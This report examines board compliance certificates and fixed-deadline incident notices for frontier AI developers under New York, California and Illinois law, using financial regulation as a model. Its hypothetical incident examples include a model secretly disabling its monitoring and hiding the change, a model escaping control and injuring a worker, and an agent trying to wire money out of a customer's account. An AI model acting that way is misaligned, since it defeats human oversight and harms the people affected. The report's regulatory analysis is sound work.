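# Board compliance certificates and fixed-deadline incident notices for frontier AI developers

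## What the two duties are and which AI developers they concern

An annual compliance certificate, also called an attestation or certification in this report, is a signed statement to a regulator that a company met stated requirements over a stated period, usually the year just ended. An incident notice tells the regulator that a defined event has happened, and is due within a fixed number of hours or days. Financial regulators have long required both from banks and insurers. Legislators now require incident notices from the companies that train the most capable AI models, and some proposals would also require compliance certificates.

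A certificate has force because a named senior person signs it to vouch for the firm's compliance. If the claim turns out to be false, the regulator can ask that person what they checked before signing. This is also supposed to change behaviour during the year, because someone who knows in January that they must sign the following spring has a reason to find out where the firm falls short.

A developer sends an incident notice to tell an authority about one event while the authority can still act on it, such as by warning other developers or sending the police. Unlike the certificate, the notice doesn't assess the developer's compliance over the year. Speed matters more than completeness, and a first notice will often contain errors. Errors in a certificate are less excusable because the signatory has had months to check it.

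### How a certificate differs from audits, frameworks and system cards

A compliance certificate differs from the safety documents that AI developers already publish. A frontier AI framework is the developer's published set of protocols for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The state laws define that, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. A developer might promise in its framework that staff will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, and a certificate would cover whether they did so last year. A system card, or model card, is narrower than a framework and describes a single model at release, including its test results and known limits. A company could publish an excellent card for each of its models and still have ignored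 its own rules on internal use between releases.

In an audit, an outsider examines the evidence and reports a finding, whereas a certificate comes from the firm's own officers. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Cooley, presents the new Illinois law as a step from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (a text from before final passage), the lead auditor must sign the yearly audit report to certify its results. This is about as close as the US state laws come to a compliance signature, but the signer works outside the company and the signature commits no director to anything.

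The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, penalizes some of what a false certificate would involve. A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Breaking the framework can also bring a civil penalty. But the developer has to describe the steps it took only when it releases each model. It does not have to state once a year whether it complied, and no individual has to sign.

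### The five parts of a notice duty

A notice duty has a trigger, a reportability threshold, a deadline, a recipient and required content. It helps to keep these parts separate, because people who disagree about whether a notice was late may well be disagreeing about the trigger, or about whether the event was reportable at all. The example here is New York's rule.

The *trigger* is the moment from which the deadline runs. New York has two: a determination that an incident has occurred, and the developer learning enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. Suppose an engineer reads logs at 10 a.m. on Monday showing that a model secretly disabled its monitoring, and the company's incident committee confirms this at 3 p.m. on Wednesday. If the logs were enough for a reasonable belief, the cautious reading puts the deadline at 10 a.m. on Thursday rather than 3 p.m. on Saturday. The statute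 joins the two triggers with "or" and does not expressly make the earlier one govern. But National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide, warns companies against assuming that they can always wait for final confirmation, and working from the earlier trigger seems to be the only safe approach.

The *reportability threshold* is the test an event must meet before any notice is due. The RAISE Act now counts stolen model weights as a critical safety incident, the category that developers must report, only where death or bodily injury results. If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the theft alone would not require a notice. The original 2025 text listed theft of weights as an incident without an injury condition, according to an earlier summary in the National Law Review, so the same theft could have required a notice under that version.

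The *deadline* is the time allowed. A developer that forms its reasonable belief at 6 p.m. on a Friday has until 6 p.m. on Monday under New York's 72-hour rule. California allows 15 days.

The *recipient* is the authority that must get the notice, and there can be more than one. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control in a factory, injures a worker and is still running the machinery. New York requires disclosure to an appropriate authority within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, so the developer calls the police that afternoon. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, reads the Act as still requiring a separate report to the state's AI office within 72 hours.

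New York's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A first notice could therefore be two sentences long: "On March 3, a model in internal use altered the software that monitors it and hid the change from staff. We consider this reportable because the deception took place outside any test and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk." The developer may file an amended report when it learns more.

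### Weights, misuse and near misses

Model weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts and that help determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's account bans, usage monitoring or server-side filters, and the developer cannot recall a stolen copy.

Misuse is harmful use of a model by a customer or other user, with or without authorized access. A paying subscriber who gets a model to write ransomware and a criminal who does the same through a hijacked account are both misusing it, though neither obtains the model's weights.

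A near miss is an event that could have caused reportable harm but did not, because of a safeguard or luck. For example, an AI agent (a model that acts through software tools) tries to wire money out of a customer's account, and the bank's fraud check blocks the transfer.

The New York State Legislature did not define "misuse" or "near miss", so a developer has to fit such events into the Act's four kinds of critical safety incident. Three of the four require harm that has already happened. The fourth, which involves a deceptive model like the one in the sample notice above, does not.

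### Which developers the laws cover

California, New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds to define frontier developers and large frontier developers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

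The first number is the total number of operations used to train a model, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, an otherwise useful think tank comparison of nine approaches to frontier AI, mistakenly gives the unit as operations per second, which would measure hardware speed.

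Alder, an invented start-up, has 60 employees and had revenue of $40 million last year. It spends 9 × 10^25 operations on initial training and another 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns from scored attempts. Neither stage exceeds the threshold alone, but together they total 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which makes Alder a frontier developer. If Alder already planned the second stage when it began training, it probably became a frontier developer on the first day, because New York's definition also covers anyone who has started a run and intends to use that much computing power.

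Birch, also invented, trains a model of the same size and earns only $20 million itself, but its parent group took in $3 billion. Affiliates' revenue counts, and Birch is a large frontier developer. Among real companies, OpenAI and Anthropic must register in New York as large developers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The two invented firms would face different duties there:

| Under the RAISE Act | Alder | Birch |
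|---|---|---|
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a basic transparency report with each new model | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | No | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every quarter | No | Yes |
| File a disclosure statement and pay a share of the AI office's costs | No | Yes |
| Civil penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per later violation | Not named in the clause | Yes |

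The first row shows that the incident duty binds every frontier developer, which is easy to miss. The Paypers, for example, describes the Act as applying to large developers. The last row shows that the penalty clause names only large frontier developers, even for unreported incidents, so Alder has a duty to report but faces no obvious fine for failing to do so. Alder would be rash to rely on this, since the Act leaves other legal duties and remedies intact.

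It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that downloads another developer's frontier model and lightly fine-tunes it. The model's total computing power includes the original training run, which suggests that the company is covered. However, New York's definition of a developer depends on the computing power that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that it may not be. The guide in the National Law Review recommends a closer assessment for fine-tuners but does not settle the question. The Act applies to any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, so companies with headquarters elsewhere are not exempt on that basis. Academic research at the state's accredited universities is exempt.

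### The position in December 2026

Several places legally require incident notices by a fixed deadline, but none of them appears to require the annual certificate. California's 15-day duty has been in force since January 2026. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines that vary with severity. New York and Illinois have each enacted a 72-hour duty that starts on January 1, 2027. Under the engrossed bill's timetable, Illinois will also require yearly outside audits from 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still proposals when CSIS compared them in June. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) treats the three state laws as a de facto national standard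 for incident reporting.

The evidence for that absence is stronger for New York and Illinois than for California and the EU. New York's Act contains no annual certificate. The nearest filing is the disclosure statement, which large developers renew at least every two years and which covers names, addresses, owners and contact persons, not compliance. In Illinois, the engrossed bill's framework, audit and incident provisions require a signature from the auditor but not from any officer. For California and the EU, the evidence is indirect. CSIS lists duties that recur across the regimes, including published frameworks, risk assessment and incident reporting, but not a signed annual certificate. Because the list covers only common duties, it could omit a certificate that one regime requires, so anyone advising a board should check the California statute and the EU texts before telling directors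 that they have no certificate to sign.

New York could also change the answer without a new statute. Section 1429 of its General Business Law authorizes the state's AI office to adopt rules implementing the Act, and to consider additional reporting or publication requirements where it determines that these would facilitate safety and transparency. The section's expressly open-ended list of examples includes providing information after an incident and sending frameworks to the office. It is arguable whether this power covers a certificate. A yearly statement of compliance is a kind of report, which favours the office. But every listed example concerns supplying information, and a developer could argue that making an executive personally vouch for the company is a different sort of burden. The power begins only on January 1, 2027, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section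 1429*, and the press had reported no rule under it by the end of November.

### Why finance is the model

New York's AI office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), sits inside the state's Department of Financial Services. That department supervises banks and insurers, and its cybersecurity regulation already requires both a yearly certificate and a 72-hour notice. California gave the equivalent job to its Office of Emergency Services, and Illinois to its emergency management agency. The law firm Jones Walker calls New York's choice a distinguishing feature of the Act and points to the department's reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that department staff with cybersecurity expertise were already working on the Act's implementation, and that Governor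 Kathy Hochul was looking for ways to build on the law. This doesn't prove that a certificate is coming, but DIGIT has the rulemaking power and its colleagues in the department handle certificates every year.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that also draws on the vocabulary of finance. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and listed companies organize their financial reporting the same way. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers: technical controls, an internal oversight team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. None of them is a signed statement to a regulator. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states exchange confidential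 AI safety reports over an existing financial-regulatory platform.

The analogy with banks is weakest when it comes to who writes the requirements. A bank certifies compliance with requirements that its regulator largely wrote, while a frontier developer would mostly be certifying compliance with a framework it wrote itself, and could make signing less risky by promising less. New York limits this to a degree, since a framework must cover ten listed subjects and the developer must publish a justification within 30 days of any material change. But the developer still chooses the risk thresholds and the safeguards.

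## How financial regulators design the annual compliance certificate

Every spring the New York Department of Financial Services, which also houses the state's new AI office, collects a compliance certificate from the banks, insurers, mortgage lenders and other firms it licenses. Section 500.17(b) of the department's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR 500 (usually called Part 500), requires the certificate. The department rewrote that section in 2023, and comparing the two versions shows which parts of the original design it thought needed fixing.

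### The April 15 filing

The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* requires a firm to file, by April 15 each year, either a certificate that it "materially complied" with Part 500 during the previous calendar year or an acknowledgment of noncompliance. An acknowledgment must identify every section that the firm did not materially comply with, describe the nature and extent of the failure, and give a timeline for fixing it or confirm that the fix is complete.

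Suppose an insurer called Cedar discovers in October that its claims department has been using email since February without multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Cedar turns the control on in November. The control is working when Cedar files the following April, but the filing covers the whole previous year, so Cedar has to decide whether nine months without the control was a material failure. If it was, Cedar files an acknowledgment that names the multi-factor authentication requirement (section 500.12), describes the nine months and confirms the repair. Cedar can't file the certificate instead on the grounds that it has since fixed the problem.

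The amendment does not define "materially". According to BakerHostetler's *Are You Ready for It?*, a law firm's guide to the new filing, the department told commenters that the answer depends on factors including how severe a failure was and how long it lasted, and that several violations which are immaterial alone can be material together. One dormant account that lacked the second check for a weekend would probably be immaterial, but thirty such lapses in different departments might be material, because they would suggest that nobody was checking. Cedar therefore needs someone with knowledge of every department to review all the year's gaps together before anyone signs.

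A firm can truthfully certify material compliance and still have broken the rule. Section 500.20 makes a single failure to meet an obligation a violation, and lists as an example a material failure to comply with any section for any 24-hour period. An accurate certificate therefore does not protect a firm from a penalty for a failure during the year it covers. The amendment also gives no immunity to a firm that files an acknowledgment, but it lists factors that the department must weigh when it sets a penalty, including good faith, cooperation and whether the firm provided false or misleading information. A firm that acknowledged a failure should do better on those factors than a firm that certified compliance on the same facts.

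### The evidence behind the signature

A certificate must rest on data and documentation sufficient to "accurately determine and demonstrate" material compliance. The firm needs enough evidence to judge correctly whether it complies, and enough of a record for an examiner to check how it reached that conclusion. The material can come from officers, employees and outside vendors, and can include reports, schedules and internal certifications. A firm can so use sub-certificates, in which a manager signs for one area, as evidence, though sub-certificates without supporting documentation would demonstrate little.

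For multi-factor authentication, Cedar's file might hold monthly exports showing which accounts had it enabled, the chief information security officer's written approval of any substitute controls, and a signed statement from the head of IT. Part 500 allows substitutes only if that officer approves them in writing and reviews them at least once a year. Without the approval, a substitute that Cedar thought was permitted could be a compliance gap.

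The firm keeps this file itself, and BakerHostetler notes that the department has told firms not to attach supporting documents to their filings. The firm must hold the documents for five years and produce them on request. An examiner must therefore still be able to read the file for an April 15, 2027 filing in April 2032, when both signatories may have left.

The file must also identify the areas, systems and processes that "require or required" material improvement, with the remedial work and the timelines. The past tense keeps repaired weaknesses in the record. An examiner may therefore find a long list of problems behind a clean certificate, and will want to know why the signatories thought these did not amount to material noncompliance. A short memorandum written at the time would be much better evidence of their reasoning than an executive's memory four years later.

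### Who can sign

The firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must both sign, whichever document the firm files. If the firm has no chief information security officer, the senior officer responsible for its cybersecurity program signs instead. BakerHostetler reports that the department, in its replies to comments, described the first signatory as the chief executive or other highest-ranking executive, meaning the person in charge of the business. The duty falls on the licensed firm, so if an overseas parent company owns a New York insurer, the head of the insurer would presumably sign rather than the parent's chief executive.

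Section 500.4 allows an affiliate or an outside provider to employ the security chief, so one of the two signatures can come from someone the licensed firm does not employ. The firm remains responsible for compliance.

At small firms, one person may provide both signatures. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, guidance from a trade association of insurance agencies, tells an agency head who also runs cybersecurity to sign in both spaces. Most of the association's members have no chief information security officer, and 92% qualify for a limited exemption, so they certify only the sections that apply to them. Two signatures are useful when one signatory controls the budget and the other knows the systems, but they add no second check when the same person signs twice.

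Executives sign the certificate, not the board. The 2023 amendment separately requires the board to understand cybersecurity well enough to oversee it, review management reports regularly, and confirm that management has allocated sufficient resources. The security chief must report to the board in writing at least once a year, including on plans for remedying material inadequacies, but the report does not have to be timed to the certificate's April 15 deadline. If a firm schedules it for September, its executives could sign the following April on matters the board last heard about seven months earlier. A board that wants to know what its executives are about to sign should therefore ask for the report in March.

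### What the 2023 amendment changed

Arnold & Porter's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500* (2017) includes the original form. The board, or one or more senior officers, certified that they had reviewed documents and opinions "as necessary" and that, to the best of their knowledge, the cybersecurity program complied with Part 500. The board's chair or a senior officer signed the form. "Senior officer" included people responsible for operations, information systems, compliance or risk, so a firm's head of compliance could sign without the chief executive ever seeing the form.

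The 2017 rule's most awkward feature was that it made no allowance for small failures. BakerHostetler explains that a firm could not certify if it had found any noncompliance, however minor or quickly fixed. Nor could the firm file an acknowledgment of noncompliance instead. A conscientious firm with one trivial lapse therefore had to choose between filing a false certificate and filing none. Less conscientious firms probably learned to treat the certificate as a formality, since few large organizations go a year without a lapse.

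The 2023 text lowers the standard to material compliance, but it also removes the qualifier "to the best of" the signatories' knowledge. Under the old form, an executive who had asked very few questions could still sign truthfully, because the statement covered only what they knew. The certificate must now rest on sufficient evidence, so a firm that complied but cannot show it has a defective filing.

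The amendment also specified that the filing covers compliance "during the prior calendar year". The 2017 rule required a firm to certify that it "is in compliance", and the form combined an "as of" date with a reference to the year ended. A firm that closed a gap in January, before filing in February, could have argued that it was compliant when it signed, but the new wording rules out that argument.

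BakerHostetler links the new requirement for two named signatories to the department's wish for both executives to have "active involvement with cybersecurity compliance". The reform did not change the filing date, which the department had already moved from February 15, the date in the 2017 rule, to April 15.

### The board resolution in New York's transaction monitoring rule

The same department sets different signature requirements in its transaction monitoring rule, 3 NYCRR Part 504, which applies to state-chartered banks, New York branches of foreign banks, check cashers and money transmitters. These institutions must run one program that looks for suspicious transactions after they happen and another that blocks payments to people under sanctions. By April 15 each year, each institution must file either a board resolution signed by every director or a compliance finding by one or more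 senior officers.

Whoever signs the Part 504 certificate states that they have reviewed the necessary documents and taken all steps necessary to confirm that the institution has a compliant program, and that to the best of their knowledge the program complies. The wording closely resembles that of the 2017 cybersecurity form, and the 2023 amendment did not change Part 504. The knowledge qualifier protects signatories less than it appears to, because they also vouch for the steps they took. A director who signs after a ten-minute discussion has made a doubtful statement even if the program turns out to be sound.

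The department's harsher 2015 proposal required a senior officer to certify and warned of criminal penalties for an incorrect or false filing. The final rule of 2016 dropped the warning and added the board resolution. These changes look like a concession to the worry that compliance officers would face criminal liability personally for systems they did not fully control.

A board resolution requires every director to at least read the statement. But directors can more easily disown a responsibility that a dozen people share, and outside directors know less about the software than the people who run it. The cybersecurity rule now requires two executives to sign, while the board provides oversight. This division seems better because each group is responsible for something it can plausibly know about.

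### Sarbanes-Oxley and the role of knowledge

The best-known executive certificates in finance come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act has two certification provisions, and both apply to the chief executive and chief financial officer of a company that files reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

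Under section 302, the two officers certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report. They also certify that, based on their knowledge, it contains no untrue or misleading statement of a material fact and its financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They accept responsibility for the company's internal controls and state that they have evaluated them. Finally, they certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant deficiencies in those controls, and about any fraud, material or not, by managers or by employees with a significant role in the controls. New York's cybersecurity certificate doesn't require its signers to state that they have reported such problems to people who can act on them.

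Section 906, a criminal statute, requires the officers to attach a written statement that the report fully complies with the securities law on periodic reporting and fairly presents the company's finances. An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet those requirements faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. If the officer does so willfully, the maximums rise to $5 million and 20 years.

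The word "knowing" protects people who make honest mistakes, but it also makes section 906 hard to use. A prosecutor has to show what the signatory knew, and a chief executive can say that subordinates hid the truth. In 2005, in the first prosecution of a chief executive for false certification under the Act, a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud. Part 500 has no prison term of its own (a deliberate lie could still be a crime under New York's general law on false filings), but the department can act on a certificate that the facts or the company's records do not support, without proving what anyone knew or intended.

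Item 106 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rulebook for what companies must disclose, was adopted in 2023. It requires a company to describe in its annual report how its board oversees cybersecurity risk, which committee is responsible if there is one, how that committee learns about the risks, and what part management plays. It does not require the company to certify, or even claim, that this oversight is adequate or that the company complied with any security standard. A company whose board hears about cybersecurity once a year can satisfy Item 106 by accurately saying so. But the chief executive and finance chief certify the annual report under section 302, so a knowingly false account of board oversight could make their certificate false too.

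| Rule | Who signs | What they vouch for | Role of knowledge | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part 500 (cybersecurity) | Highest-ranking executive and security chief | Material compliance last year, or a list of failures | No knowledge qualifier in the text; sufficient evidence required | Civil penalty |
| Part 504 (transaction monitoring) | Every director, or senior officers | A compliant program and the steps taken to confirm it | "To the best of" their knowledge | Enforcement by the department |
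| Sarbanes-Oxley 302 | Chief executive and finance chief | An accurate report, evaluated controls, deficiencies passed on | Based on the officer's knowledge | SEC enforcement |
| Sarbanes-Oxley 906 | Chief executive and finance chief | A report that complies and presents finances fairly | Crime only if the officer knew | Up to $5 million and 20 years |
| Item 106 | No separate signature | Nothing; the company describes its oversight | Not applicable | Liability for misleading disclosure |

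### Certificates that turned out to be false

In New York's enforcement cases, the firm had usually certified compliance even though a control did not exist or did not cover everything it should have. The department then settles through a consent order, in which the firm accepts findings and a penalty.

Residential Mortgage Services, a mortgage lender based in Maine, certified its compliance for 2019 while the department was examining it. Regulation Tomorrow reports that the examination began in March 2020 and found that the company had never fully investigated a data breach. The company also lacked a comprehensive cybersecurity risk assessment, according to Arnold & Porter's *NYDFS Continues Tough Enforcement of New York's Cybersecurity Regulation* (2021). This gap was serious because Part 500 requires a firm to base its whole program on that assessment. The company paid a $1.5 million penalty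 in March 2021. Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments* (2021) describes the penalty as a possible sign of closer scrutiny to come.

The next case, a month later, involved National Securities, which held a New York insurance license. The company suffered four incidents between 2018 and 2020, and phishing (fraudulent messages that trick staff into giving up passwords) was the suspected cause of each. It told various other regulators about all four but told the department about only two (Clifford Chance, 2021). It had also failed to put multi-factor authentication, or an equivalent, on its email, yet it had filed a certificate of compliance for 2018 on time. It paid $3 million, which Akin Gump called the largest published fine under the regulation at that point.

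Lawyers' accounts differ slightly on why that certificate was false. JD Supra attributes the finding to the incomplete authentication, while Akin Gump also cites the failure to notify the department. The unreported events occurred in April 2018 and March 2019, and only the first falls in the year the certificate covered. Either way, a missed incident notice can make a certificate false, because the duty to notify the department within 72 hours is one of the requirements the firm certifies.

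Robinhood Crypto is the largest of these cases, and it involved both New York certificates. In August 2022 the company, which trades digital currencies for retail customers, agreed to pay $30 million. It had relied on a manual system to monitor transactions long after its customer numbers and trading volume had outgrown it, and its cybersecurity program had serious gaps. The department found that the company should not have made its 2019 certification of compliance with Part 504 and Part 500. The monitoring system existed but was too weak for the size of the business, so a signatory who asked only whether a control was in place would have missed the problem.

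Healthplex, a dental insurance administrator that paid $2 million in August 2025, is a less clear example. An employee fell for a phishing email, giving an intruder access to a mailbox with more than 100,000 messages accumulated over 20 years, according to Paul Hastings. Steptoe reports that the company had moved its email to a new system in 2021 without multi-factor authentication for web access, and had no policy for disposing of old data there. It also waited over four months to notify the department. National Law Review concludes from the case that annual certificates must be accurate, but the missing controls and late notice are better documented than any finding about a particular certificate, so it is safer to cite Healthplex for those failures than as proof of a false certificate.

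The cases reported in 2026 offer even less of that proof. In April, Delta Dental paid $2.25 million for keeping data too long, notifying the department late and lacking an adequate incident response policy, according to Hunton's *Delta Dental Agrees to $2.25 Million Settlement with NYDFS*. In August, a money transmitter paid $250,000 over weak risk assessments and software-update policies, according to National Law Review's *NYDFS Secures $250,000 Cybersecurity Settlement with Money Transmitter*. Neither account lists a false certificate among the violations.

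The same is true of *Rocket Mortgage agrees to pay New York $6.75M in cybersecurity penalties* (LaMantia, 2026), which describes November's settlements. Mr. Cooper, a mortgage company, paid $4.75 million after a breach that exposed the data of 14.7 million people, and Rocket, which later bought it, paid $2 million. Rocket had failed to report six email break-ins between December 2019 and August 2021, and the department learned of them only during an on-site examination in October 2021. These facts closely resemble those at National Securities. But settlements can omit charges and news reports can omit findings, so anyone citing these as cases with or without a false certificate should read the consent orders.

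Each penalty covered several violations, so nobody can say how much of National Securities' $3 million penalty was for the certificate. In the three clear cases, the settlements fined the company but not whoever signed the certificate.

### Whether signing changes anything

Critics say that certificates produce paperwork, and that a firm that fears liability will hire lawyers to build a file, ask many managers to sign statements that protect the person above them, and fix very little. The Residential Mortgage Services case supports this criticism. The company's certificate did not reveal the neglected breach, which examiners found themselves. Examiners also found Rocket's six unreported incidents, although the yearly filing duty applied throughout that period.

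Defenders of the certificate reply that requiring a signature brings problems to senior executives' attention. An executive who must sign has a reason to look for gaps first, and can ask managers to sign sub-certificates. Those managers would rather mention an unprotected mailbox now than answer for it later. The 2017 form did little to support this process, because the chief executive did not have to sign it and a firm that found a problem had no form it could honestly file. Defenders can fairly blame the early failures on that design and say that the acknowledgment now gives firms a way to report problems. The redesign is reasonable, but it does not prove that anyone behaves differently.

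Most of the research concerns financial statements, because an unusual SEC order in 2002 let researchers see whether share prices moved when executives signed. In June of that year, shortly before Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of more than 900 large companies to swear to the accuracy of their recent reports. Most had to do so by August 14.

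Studies disagree about whether investors value executives' certification of financial statements. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, compared companies that certified on time with companies that did not and found no meaningful market reaction for either group. Chang, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, found that certification raised the market value of the companies that filed and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices for their shares, a common sign that investors worry less about trading against someone better informed. Hirtle (2006), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, studied 42 bank holding companies and also found positive returns. Banks are hard for outsiders to value, so investors may learn more from a bank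 executive's oath than from a retail executive's.

None of these studies measures company conduct. A stock price can rise because investors are relieved, even if nothing changes inside the company, or stay flat because investors had already worked out which companies were sound. Other accounting news in the summer of 2002 may also have moved prices. The results apply poorly to New York's filings because Part 500 makes those filings subject to exemptions from public disclosure, so investors will not normally see them.

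*Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?* (Lobo and Zhou, 2006) came closer to measuring conduct by comparing companies' accounts before and after the certification requirement. Afterwards, managers made less use of accounting estimates that raise reported profits, and companies recognized losses more quickly relative to gains. Both changes would be expected if signing made executives more careful. However, the same period brought a new audit regulator, heavier penalties for fraud and the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, and there was no comparable group of large listed American companies whose executives did not have to sign. The study can show that reporting became more cautious, but it can't separate the effect of signing from the effects of these other events.

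For now, the best-documented use of a certificate is in enforcement after something has gone wrong. The department can compare a firm's dated, signed claim with the state of its systems and charge a false claim as a separate violation. Whether certificates also prevent failures is much less certain, but New York has better data for studying this than the stock-price research used. Each April since 2024, firms have either certified compliance or acknowledged noncompliance. If the department compared those filings with what its examiners later found at the same firms, it could at least learn how often firms that certified compliance were in fact compliant.

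## Preparing and signing a certificate at a frontier AI developer

No law yet requires a frontier developer to sign a compliance certificate, but developers already need most of the evidence for one. The state laws penalize false claims about compliance with a frontier AI framework, so a chief executive who tells a legislator "we followed our framework last year" should be able to prove it. A future AI certificate would probably resemble the one in New York's cybersecurity rule (23 NYCRR 500.17(b)), in which the signers either certify material compliance or acknowledge noncompliance.

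### The certificate in California's SB 1047

The California Legislature passed a version of this certificate in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), usually called SB 1047, but the bill never became law. It was meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest models. An early draft would have required a yearly certification of compliance, signed by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. By April 2024, the version published as *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024) would have required that officer to sign under penalty of perjury.

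Under the June draft, the officer would have described the model's hazardous capabilities, reported test results, and assessed the risk that the developer could follow its own safety protocol and still fail to prevent harm. A developer could also have claimed an exemption before training a model, by certifying under penalty of perjury why it expected the model to lack hazardous capabilities. The oath covered only the basis for that prediction. The draft excused a good-faith error if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it complied.

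The bill that the California Legislature passed in August no longer had the perjury clause. Instead, the officer would sign a "statement of compliance" and submit it to the attorney general within 30 days of first using or releasing the model for anything beyond training and evaluation, and then every year while the model remained in use. The statement would have to describe how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials they reviewed, the testing that supported the statement, and contact details for any third party they relied on. The final bill would also require yearly outside audits from 2026, two years earlier than under the committee amendments that the California Assembly had analyzed.

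The final wording was less frightening for the signatory but probably the better design. Prosecutors struggle to prove what an officer knew, while anyone can read an officer's account of their checks and see if the officer did little more than hold one meeting. The choice of signatory was still weak, because a chief technology officer could sign alone for work done by their own teams.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. According to Cooley (2024), he disagreed with its focus on the largest models and thought the threshold was not supported by adequate data. Neither objection concerned the certificate, so the veto is poor evidence that California rejected the certificate requirement.

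### Turning the framework into a list

Preparing a certificate starts with a list of everything the developer has promised or must do by law. In New York, a promise in a large frontier developer's framework is also a legal duty, even if the employee who drafted it thought of it as a statement of values. Section 1421 of the General Business Law, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), requires the developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework.

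Birch, the invented large developer with a rich parent group, can use the Act's ten framework subjects as headings. These include capability thresholds, mitigations, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, incident response, and risks from internal use, such as a model circumventing oversight. Birch then adds duties the Act imposes separately, such as the yearly review of the framework, the transparency report for each new model, and incident notices. A missed notice could make the certificate false, as it can under the cybersecurity rule.

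Birch's compliance team reads the framework sentence by sentence and finds 60 commitments. Each needs an owner who can fix a failure and a test that someone other than the owner can run. Four entries might look like this:

| Commitment | Owner | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23. Complete cyber, biological and autonomy tests, and get written approval, before deployment or extensive internal use | Head of safety | Compare the dates of tests, approval and launch | Test reports, approvals, launch logs |
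| 31. Two people approve any copying of model weights | Head of security | Match every copy in the storage logs to an approval | Storage logs, approval records |
| 44. Outside experts assess each new flagship model | Head of evaluations | Check the experts' scope, access and report date | Contract, report, access records |
| 52. Staff send suspected incidents to the legal team within four hours | General counsel | Review all logged events, including those judged not reportable | Time-stamped incident log |

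Some sentences won't fit in the table because nobody can test them. The team has to either define a claim like "we apply industry-leading safeguards" or propose removing it. SB 1047 would have required developers to state their protocols objectively and in enough detail for a third party to check whether they had followed them. New York has no equivalent rule, but SB 1047's standard is a sensible one for drafting a framework that somebody will later certify.

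The certificate covers the whole year. If Birch changes the framework in June, it needs to judge its conduct before the change against the old version, even if the new one is looser, and its conduct afterward against the new one.

### Collecting evidence and sub-certificates

According to the subtitle of *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026), oversight begins too late without contemporaneous records and truly independent verification. Such records are especially important for AI developers because models change so often. If Birch retires a model in July, its staff may be unable to repeat the model's March test the following January, and testing the replacement would prove nothing about the old model. Each test report should therefore identify the exact model version, the tools and safeguards enabled during the test, the results, and the person who reviewed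 them. People remember launches as later and more orderly than they were, so launch dates should come from the deployment system.

Section 1421 sets a five-year retention period only for information that a developer redacts from its published documents. Birch would be wise to keep its test evidence for at least as long, because an investigator may ask about a model years after its release.

Every quarter, each owner signs a sub-certificate. Birch's form requires the owner to state facts: "My team launched 27 models or updates this quarter. I compared the launch log with the approvals. The exceptions were as follows." An owner who lists no exceptions has made a specific claim that a reviewer can check in an afternoon. A statement that "to the best of my knowledge, my area complied" is nearly useless, because a busy manager can sign it without opening a log.

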